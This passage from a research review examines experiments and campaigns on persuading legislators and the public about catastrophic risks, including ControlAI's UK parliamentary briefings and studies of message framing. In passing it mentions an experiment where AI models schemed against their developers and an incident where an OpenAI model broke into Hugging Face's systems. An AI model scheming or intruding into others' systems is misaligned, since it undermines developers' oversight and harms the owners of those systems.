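| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but more than tripled its chance of meeting someone senior. Twelve of the 64 offices that heard about donors offered a senior person, against seven of the other 127. These numbers are small, and only eight representatives came in person, too few to be confident that donations affected whether they attended.

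The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the emails. The bill never came to a vote.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran an experiment using freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had better access. This differs from the result for meeting requests, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because officials have a legal duty to answer freedom-of-information requests, whereas a scheduler is free to decide who meets the chief of staff.

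Few research groups could offer a dozen donors in every district, and one that advertised its members' donations would struggle to be seen as impartial. Kalla and Broockman also ranked officials by seniority, which put legislative assistants in the middle, although an assistant may in practice decide a bill's wording.

### Briefings on real bills

Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, studied what happens once a meeting takes place. He became an unpaid intern for a southern state legislature's veterans' caucus, a cross-party group interested in former soldiers. In 2015 he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills, drew four of the bills at random for each of 76 legislators, and discussed them with the legislator for about 15 minutes. All 76 agreed to meet him, which an outside campaigner couldn't expect.

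In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer reports that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he hadn't, an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or more than 60% in relative terms. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he described this as roughly one extra cosponsor for every twenty legislators briefed. The effect was modest even though the briefings came from a trusted source and covered bills to help veterans, which hardly anyone opposed. An outsider asking for limits on a powerful industry would probably have a smaller effect.

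Support didn't guarantee that a bill would become law. One of the bills would have kept students in military training from losing a scholarship for taking extra courses. It was popular but failed, probably because it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year.

The effect was strongest among legislators who had often supported the same sponsors' other bills. Those least inclined to support a sponsor barely changed, so information widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else. But in another experiment by Zelizer, a cross-party group of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills, and this raised support most among members of the party opposing the bill's sponsor. For an issue at risk of becoming partisan, a joint session for both parties may therefore be better than private briefings. However, people chose to join that group, so they may have been unusually willing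 to listen to opponents.

One of the 16 veterans' bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but legislators who had heard about the error were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but it gives some support to the fear that a bad first impression can last even after the problem is fixed.

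Briefings also affected legislators who did not attend. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 partly to see whether information passed between them. In the interview he estimated the effect on an officemate at about 60% of the effect on the person briefed. The assistants sat together in a common room and talked all day, which led him to say that "assistants really rule the world". An advocate who briefs one office may therefore reach others, but Zelizer expected this much less on prominent or contested issues, where legislators already know more.

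### Researchers matched with congressional offices

Zelizer chose the subjects of his briefings, but researchers can also start by asking an office what it needs. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested one such programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which did no lobbying. Its staff first interviewed a congressional office about its plans for child and family policy. They then trained researchers with relevant expertise, grouped them into small teams and arranged meetings with the office. Some offices later asked for briefings, fact sheets or comments on draft bills.

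The 2019 trial included 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Control offices received research-based material that was already public, and control researchers got ordinary training on how to engage with policy. The staff who answered for the offices were mostly legislative assistants and aides, and only two were chiefs of staff.

Within six months of the programme's start, 23.3% more of the matched offices than of the control offices had introduced a bill that referred to research. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed what the bills contained. But the measure counted any reference to research, including a call for more studies, so a bill could count as a success without following any evidence. The trial also didn't measure whether the bills became law.

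Staff in the matched offices also valued research 7% more for understanding issues. The trial found no difference in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending a position they already held. This fits Weiss's view that conceptual use is more common than instrumental use.

The programme also affected the researchers. Those who took part kept up their policy activity and saw more benefit in it for their own work, while those in the control group became less active during the trial and saw less benefit. An existential-risk organisation that finds the right office and handles the arrangements may likewise get help from scientists who would never have written to a legislator on their own.

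### Mayors who could adopt a policy

Brazilian mayors can often act alone on local matters, while legislators need many other people to agree, so it is easier to see whether research changes policy by studying mayors. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local presenter summarised trials of such letters, showed a template and handed out a short written brief.

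Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending reminders. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points.

That figure is the effect of attending, and most invited mayors did not attend. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is slightly less than four percentage points, or one extra municipality using the policy for about every 26 invitations. This is impressive for a single short session, and because the outcome was a policy in use, it is the best evidence here that telling officials about research can change what a government does.

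Mayors who couldn't run again were as likely to attend and to adopt the reminder letters as those who could. This is some evidence that politicians don't act only with the next election in mind, but the letters bring in money within months, so even a mayor about to leave office could benefit from them.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. To see a result, officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They gave up more for large studies and changed their minds more after reading them, but didn't favour studies from countries closer to Brazil in income. About a quarter didn't change their estimates of the programmes' effects.

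These results suggest that some officials would use good evidence if someone brought it to them. But the letters were cheap, simple, uncontroversial and already well tested. The national association of municipalities, which the mayors trusted, also hosted the session. The session may have worked partly by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledged that a recommendation without any evidence might have done as well. Researchers can't run a trial to measure how much a grain reserve would raise survival in a volcanic winter, so they would have to rely more on models and on officials' trust in the people presenting them.

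### Why cities drop ideas that they have tested

Cities often fail to adopt even ideas they have tested themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped design each change and dealt with any political objections before the trial began. Two to six years later, the cities were using the new version in only 27% of cases.

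| Trials | Share whose new version the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Result was negative | 25% |
| Result was positive but could have been chance | 25% |
| Result was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| City had to start sending a new letter or email | 12% |
| City changed a letter or email it already sent | 67% |

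The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a change. Cities were somewhat more likely to adopt changes with larger effects, but this could be due to chance. Adoption rates differed most between changes to an existing letter or email and entirely new ones. Researchers and members of behavioural teams had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

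Trials weren't randomly assigned to use existing or new letters, so the gap might have another cause. DellaVigna and colleagues checked several possibilities and found that the gap was about as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and that it also appeared between trials in the same city. They concluded that the main cause was organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone is responsible for it, and changing the text is easy. A new letter needs a budget, a schedule and someone to manage it, and the city usually stops sending it when the trial ends.

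When asked what would help them adopt successful changes, city employees ranked support from leaders who made the changes a priority above money, staff and training. They rated stronger evidence among the least helpful. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that already sent tax reminders, though they noted other possible explanations.

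This gives existential-risk researchers a reason to look for an existing plan, budget or inspection that could include their proposal, as Taylor hoped to do with the UN's Sendai framework. A government that already reviews its food stocks every year could add a page on volcanic winter much more easily than set up a new office. But some dangers have no suitable process to join. Hardly any government, for example, has a process for deciding whether a company may build an AI system that people might lose control of. Advocates for such a process need a new institution and someone senior who wants it to continue, so better evidence alone is unlikely to be enough.

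### Testing an extinction message

None of these experiments tested a warning of extinction or loss of control on officials. The Schiffs came closest, but their two frames were economic competition and ethical effects, which an official can discuss without seeming odd. So their result doesn't show whether officials would avoid an organisation that wrote to them about human extinction.

An organisation could test this fairly cheaply by asking every state legislative office to support the same measure, such as safety testing before the release of advanced AI. It would tell a random half of the offices that the measure is meant to prevent human extinction, and the other half that it is meant to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. It would then compare the replies, the rank of whoever attended any meeting and later support for the measure. As in the CREDO Action experiment, the requests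 and meetings could be real, so the organisation would not need to deceive legislators.

The number of offices would limit how small a difference the experiment could detect. Suppose 10% of offices agree to a meeting after reading about terrorists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13% with the usual statistical test, the organisation would need about 1,800 offices for each version. The roughly 7,300 state offices would be enough, but Congress has only 535 voting members, so an experiment there could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as a rise from 10% to about 18%.

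The organisation could also measure lost access, the harm that supporters of moderated framing worry about most. Six months later, it could send every office the same ordinary request, such as an invitation to a briefing on cyberattacks. A lower reply rate from offices that had read about extinction would be direct evidence of this harm. Because assistants talk to one another, the organisation should give neighbouring offices the same version. Otherwise, both groups would soon hear both arguments. Grouping offices this way would leave fewer independent comparisons, so the organisation would need more offices to detect the same difference.

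## Experiments on how the public responds to catastrophic messages

An official who privately worries about extinction still has to consider how voters would react. The official can act without looking odd if voters share the worry, but the press attacks that Taylor feared become more likely if they find it silly. The experiments on lawmakers did not test extinction messages of this kind, but researchers have tested them on ordinary citizens.

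In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that public opinion matters most on high-salience subjects, those that many people rank among the most important problems, and that organised interests and institutions largely decide the others. They cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

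Yet people readily agree with a warning when a pollster reads it to them. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. A legislator could quote the 70% to a sceptical journalist but has little reason to think many of those voters would change their vote over the issue.

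Researchers measure three responses to catastrophic messages, and a message can raise one without changing the others. Concern is how likely or serious people think a danger is. Support for regulation is whether they would approve of a government measure. Willingness to act is whether they would do something themselves, such as sign a petition or write to a legislator.

### Concern about catastrophe and about present harms

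Kayser-Bril and others argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

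Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about this much if one reader in four moved up a full point.

The results for immediate harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also made AI seem slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they lowered people's rating of how much impact such harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Only this result looks like distraction from immediate harms, and it fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The third and largest experiment found no such fall, and its participants thought immediate harms were more likely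 than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't distract people from present harms, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have less attention to spare. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, also measured whether participants would sign a petition, but their article focuses on the ratings.

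### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Johanna Roniger tested fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI on 1,200 Americans for an Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. The fearful message raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Fear was also a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. The hopeful message gained the most support for regulation in general, apparently because it convinced people that regulation could work. Both fear and hope made people more inclined to read about and discuss the subject.

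A campaigner who frightens an audience without showing that a proposed law would work may therefore raise concern but gain little support for the law. The same could well be true of a grain reserve, because people would want to know that the stored food would feed them through a volcanic winter.

The gap between concern and support for regulation was clearest among Republicans. Roniger noted that they already rated the risk higher but supported regulation less, which fits the finding that state legislators divide by party more over formal regulation than over the risks themselves. Roniger was reluctant to make firm recommendations based on the study.

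*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, found that mass-media items could raise awareness of the risk, and that people with heightened awareness widely endorsed government involvement in regulation. This doesn't show that the items caused that support, since people who already favour regulation may take in warnings more easily.

Advocates often convey the seriousness of AI risk by comparing it to better-known dangers, as the 2023 CAIS statement did with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash from people who care strongly about the other danger or don't find the comparison credible. The data don't clearly show a backlash, and some people who reject the comparison may still support action on AI.

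### Willingness to act, and what a score of 14 means

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, looked at action more directly in a randomised, preregistered trial in March 2026. Its 3,467 participants were British adults who read about harms from AI. The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores for willingness to act:

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
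|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

It would be easy to read 14 as a failing mark, or as 14% of people being willing to act. An index like this usually means neither. Researchers may begin by combining several measures, such as readiness to sign a petition and to join a group, into one average. They then choose which result will count as 0 and which as 100, and place everything else in between:

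score = 100 × (result for this harm − result at the zero point) ÷ (result at the 100 point − result at the zero point)

The essay doesn't give the formula for the trial's scores. A score of 100 presumably represents the result for environmental harm. A score of 0 could represent a control group that read about no harm at all. It can't represent the result for the weakest harm, because that was extinction, which didn't score 0.

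Suppose that zero was set at the control group's result and 100 at the environmental message's, and that the only measure was a petition. With invented numbers, if 20% of the control group signed, 30% of those who read about environmental harm and 21.4% of those who read about extinction, the extinction message would score 14. It would have raised signing by 1.4 percentage points, a small but positive effect. If the environmental message had raised signing only to 22%, a score of 14 would mean an increase of about 0.3 points. If the researchers had instead set zero at nobody signing, a 14 would mean that people who read about extinction signed about one-seventh as often as those who read about environmental harm. None of these readings implies that the extinction message had no effect or put people off.

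Chance could also explain some of the differences among the eleven harms in the trial. If the trial divided its participants evenly among these harms and a control group, each group had about 290 people. The share who signed could then differ by around seven percentage points between two groups even if their messages were equally effective. A score that averages several answers would be more precise, but the order of harms with similar scores still deserves little weight.

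More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, so it recorded some behaviour as well as intentions. But that figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which messages led people to sign.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now, and on harms to others they felt responsible for. Here too, the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who are already politically active may be quicker to anger. Still, a data centre plausibly makes people angrier than a warning about superintelligence does, since a data centre has an owner and a planning application that residents can oppose.

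A policy advocate who discussed the trial online pointed out that people who read about the use of AI in war became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a consistent result. Its most compelling story had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Perhaps people can respond to a future catastrophe if they can picture how it would happen, and the problem with many extinction messages is that they don't describe how.

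Neither Social Change Lab nor the essay's author is neutral. In the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation's director offered to advise AI campaign groups on messaging. Social Change Lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, which is relevant when environmental harm ranks first. Preregistration limits how much such sympathies can affect the analysis, but it does less to limit their effect on the wording of the messages. The proposal says the project could fail because messages that work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

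In the essay, a technology founder argues that campaigners should lead with concrete harms, and thinks events have confirmed the trial's findings. PauseAI's largest protest, held in London over extinction risk, drew about 300 people, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, and the petitioners could hope to stop a particular building.

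### Why extinction may be a weak call to action

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to cling to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage less with information they can't connect to their own experience, which makes it harder to warn them about a danger nobody has lived through.

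Earlier psychological research identified these barriers. The team's own test, in October 2025, shows which messages people preferred but not why. It compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

Jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

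This method forces people to distinguish between messages, which is useful because respondents otherwise tend to rate everything highly. But it makes every result relative, so a message that moved everybody would still finish last if the other seventeen moved them more. Three messages are also few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. People chose the other two about as often for best as for worst.

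The method also relies on people knowing what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a case where they didn't. People said they would be motivated by gentle, polite climate messages. But when Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones did better, as did ones about floods near people's homes and ones that told people what to do instead of asking. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect messages about nearby danger to do better, but a survey alone would have given the wrong advice on tone.

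Messages about jobs show the same gap. They scored highest in the message test, but people in focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the British trial, job loss scored well below environmental harm.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect opinion, which is awkward for their argument. They reply that the audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many people had lived through the bombing of cities. This is reasonable, but it makes personal experience the main explanation. If people will watch a film about mass death and then change their minds, an aversion to thinking about death can't be decisive on its own. If personal experience matters this much, ALLFED's preference for talking about harvests makes sense, because few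 people have seen a volcanic winter but most have noticed food prices rising.

Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They take the risk of extinction seriously and have no obvious reason to downplay it, but they have a professional interest in concluding that the movement needs better marketing.

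Polls don't clearly show whether extinction messages are losing their effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's report among other polls, describe concern as steady at around 60%. Differences in the questions could explain the discrepancy, and building a strategy on either trend would be unwise.

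### Starting with current problems

If people respond to what is close to them, an advocate could start there and work up to catastrophe. Engagious, an American research firm, tested this approach in the summer of 2026 by running dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows researchers which passages persuade them.

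Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. The script then moves to an emerging problem and then to future ones, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI itself becoming a threat. It ends with specific government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis.

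In July, Engagious's script supported its warning of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, more had come out about the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the firm replaced the quotes with an account of that incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

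The evidence that the sequence itself mattered is thin, because the change between rounds was not a controlled comparison. The August script also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The summary mentions no group that heard the same material in a different order. Before it started, Engagious already expected that current problems should come first. The summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

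Participants in the July research supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that is harder to dismiss. Conservatives were warier of the idea of "more regulation" than of particular rules. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Where the results only seem to conflict

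| Study | What it measured | Result for catastrophic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern | Raised concern about catastrophe, with no consistent fall in concern about present harms |
| Roniger | Concern and support for regulation | Fear raised concern most, hope raised support for regulation most |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people found most compelling | Last of six themes overall |
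| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act | Lowest score of the harms tested |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script, and support for measures | More believable after a real incident, but not needed for support |

Defenders of explicit framing can cite the first row, and critics can cite the fourth. Both results can be true, because a warning about extinction may make people more worried and still lead fewer of them to a petition than a story about water and electricity bills would.

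Advocates may not need to make the public more concerned. The Engagious participants supported safety rules without worrying about catastrophe, while the Republicans in Roniger's study worried more and supported regulation less. Advocates of a modest measure such as incident reporting may do better to show that it would work. Support for a pause in development, however, seemed to depend much more on fear.

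### From citizens to officials

Public reactions influence officials mainly through officials' fear of losing votes, so citizens' willingness to act probably matters more than their concern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites research covering nearly 1,800 US policy questions, in which average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. According to the essay, this changes once a subject comes up at town halls and decides elections. If so, angry letters from a few thousand voters would influence officials more than quiet agreement from 70% of the electorate.

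But the letter writers may be asking for the wrong thing. People who object to a data centre's water use want it moved or cancelled, and a legislator can satisfy them without requiring any safety tests. The essay expresses hope that rules passed to address more immediate harms will supply testing and oversight that also help with catastrophic risks, but calls this the least proven part of its argument.

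Some of these psychological effects presumably apply to officials too, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth. Real events also seem to affect both officials and the public. Mythos made Segerie's ministerial advisers warier of cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face incident made the focus groups warier of AI.

Other findings are less likely to apply to officials. An official who plans for pandemics or nuclear attack thinks about mass death as part of the job, and a danger becomes personal to them when it falls within their department's duties, whether or not it threatens their own children. Anger may be enough to get a citizen to sign something, but an angry official still needs legal powers and a budget to act. Roniger's result about showing that regulation can work seems the safest to apply to officials, since Nathan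 and Hyams's interviewees also wanted practical measures rather than general alarm.

Unlike legislators in a private briefing, participants in these experiments also couldn't ask anyone what the warning was based on. They read a few paragraphs or listened to a script. This difference may explain why the essay advises against leading with extinction in public but praises ControlAI for using it to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

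## Briefing records and meeting disclosures: who is reached and what follows

ControlAI has warned well over two hundred legislators in several countries about extinction and counted how many then signed a public statement. Its British campaign is the best-documented test of explicit framing so far. The campaign did not try a milder message for comparison, but its figures are based on politicians' public signatures, and enough time has passed to see some of the results.

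### How a briefing goes

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians as a policy adviser at ControlAI. She held the briefings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

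At first she looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to people cold worked better than she expected. When people didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought success depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. She recommends reading what parliamentarians have said in debates before meeting them, to learn their interests.

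She opens by showing listeners the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If she began with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, they would ask how, and an adviser from a small campaign group has little authority to answer. She gives them the list of signatories to read, and some remark on the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). She explains who the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. Then she asks what could be worrying such people and begins her explanation.

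García Martínez begins her explanation with how AI systems are made. Engineers train them on data rather than writing them line by line, and can't easily tell afterwards how they work. She shortens this to "grown, not built". In a comment on the version of her piece she posted to the forum LessWrong (leticiagarcia, 2025), she said this point corrects the common belief that if an AI system does something bad, an engineer must have programmed it to. She can then describe an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. She brings newspaper cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

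She ends the meeting by asking the politician to support the campaign and, if she remembers, to introduce her to a colleague. She keeps the argument simple because a politician who signs something will have to explain why, in their own words, to people who weren't at the meeting.

Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly as a tool to help write speeches. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Some suspected, as Kayser-Bril does, that the executives were just hyping their products. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to speak out.

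This supports Alfour's claim that many legislators haven't heard the argument, at least for Britain in early 2025. It also complicates the choice between explicit and moderated framing. ControlAI mentions extinction almost immediately, but it cites other people's authority and so avoids much of the ridicule that supporters of moderated framing fear. Advocates working on volcanoes or engineered pandemics have no comparable list of famous names, so they might find it harder to be this blunt without ridicule.

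### What the signatories agreed to

Parliamentarians are polite, so García Martínez advises ignoring their compliments and watching what they do. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had met had publicly supported the campaign, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded.

However, the statement's wording is more clever than strong. It first reports, without endorsing the view, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and says directly that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, it says that Britain can manage the risks by keeping its promise to bring in binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise before it won the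 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

ControlAI itself wants much more. In her replies on LessWrong, leticiagarcia lists a new regulator, licences for training large models, licences for big suppliers of computing power, and a power to prohibit superintelligence altogether. Each signatory of the statement has accepted that the danger is respectable enough to mention and that some regulation should follow. That is worth having, but it isn't support for any of these measures, let alone a vote for a licensing law.

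### From one in three to nearly one in two

A year later the totals were much larger, according to an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had recruited them in sixteen months, starting with no parliamentary contacts. They had held more than 160 meetings, with a conversion rate of about 48.5%.

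That rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when briefed. It leaves out people who signed by email, or in person before the meeting started. If the rate applied to all 160 meetings, about 78 people signed because of a briefing and about 47 signed some other way. ControlAI's subscribers had sent British politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the evaluators attribute only five to ten signatures to them. So a good number of signatories apparently needed no briefing, perhaps because a colleague had already signed.

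The rate also leaves out everyone who never agreed to meet. They were probably less open to the argument, so an advocate would likely get fewer than half of a legislature to sign after a briefing.

If ControlAI measured both rates in the same way, which is uncertain, the rise from a third to nearly a half means that about 24 of the first 70 people signed, and about 54 of the next 90, or 60%. The staff had practised by then, and AI was in the news more often. A hesitant MP could also see dozens of colleagues on the list, which made signing safer. Some of the later signatures may have come from people who first heard the briefing in 2025 and took a year to decide. If either of the last two explanations is right, the first signatures were the hardest to get, and campaigners who give up after six months will underestimate what they could have achieved.

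The evaluators put ControlAI's support at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two houses at Westminster without the devolved legislatures, although the 125 signatories include devolved members. The Commons has 650 seats and the Lords had roughly 800 members, while the three devolved legislatures had 279 seats between them at the time. Using those figures:

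| Legislature | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster | 93 | about 1,450 | 6.4% |
| Devolved legislatures | 32 | 279 | 11.5% |
| All | 125 | about 1,730 | 7.2% |

The correction changes little, but it shows that ControlAI did best in the legislatures with the least say over AI. Regulating AI is mostly a matter for the British government, so for this measure a signature from a member of the Scottish Parliament is close to symbolic. The count also dates from two days before elections in Scotland and Wales, so some of the 32 may have left office that same week.

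About half of the Westminster signatories were peers, who never face voters. Serving ministers can't normally sign a campaign's demands on their own government. The campaign has therefore shown that talk of extinction doesn't put off a sizeable group of backbenchers and peers. It is still unclear whether ministers, who have more to lose, would react the same way.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain to judge whether 125 signatures was a lot. They concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

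Several of the eight are hard to compare. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who were already organised against climate policies, and the Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty charity Results UK count people who joined a group, which commits them to little. That leaves three campaigns that asked national legislators to back something specific. The table divides each campaign's MPs by its length:

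| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | 125 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | about 118 | 10–20 |

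ControlAI won support from MPs no faster than Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two campaigns. It looks faster in the evaluation because the total includes peers and devolved members. Comparing only MPs is a little unfair to both ControlAI and Zero Hour. ControlAI's three staff spent much of their time on the other groups, and Zero Hour has run for more than five years, so it will already have won over its easiest supporters. The evaluators picked well-known and relatively successful campaigns, which sets a high standard for ControlAI, but they also chose the categories and did the scoring.

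Their strongest argument is that the other campaigns started with an advantage. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Before ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

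The newness of AI as a political issue also helps. leticiagarcia had expected meetings to differ by party but found that a politician's background, such as experience of regulation, mattered more. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar in US state legislatures, where the parties agreed on AI until a bill touched on an existing partisan dispute. ControlAI was asking about a subject on which the parties had taken no position and few voters had written in, whereas climate campaigners had to win over MPs who already had a position to defend.

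The comparison is more informative about signatures than about laws. The government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law two years after that. By then most MPs had signed the motion, some 200,000 people had written letters and more than a hundred organisations had joined the campaign. Zero Hour has had twice as many parliamentary signatories as ControlAI and is still campaigning for its bill. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list is cross-party, so it should survive a change of government better than the Network's did, but some of its signatories will also retire or lose their seats.

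lgonza and the co-author also judge that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Their evidence doesn't reach that far. Even a very cheap signature could be a poor buy if signatures rarely lead to anything, and that depends on what the signatories do next.

### The amendment that became a meeting

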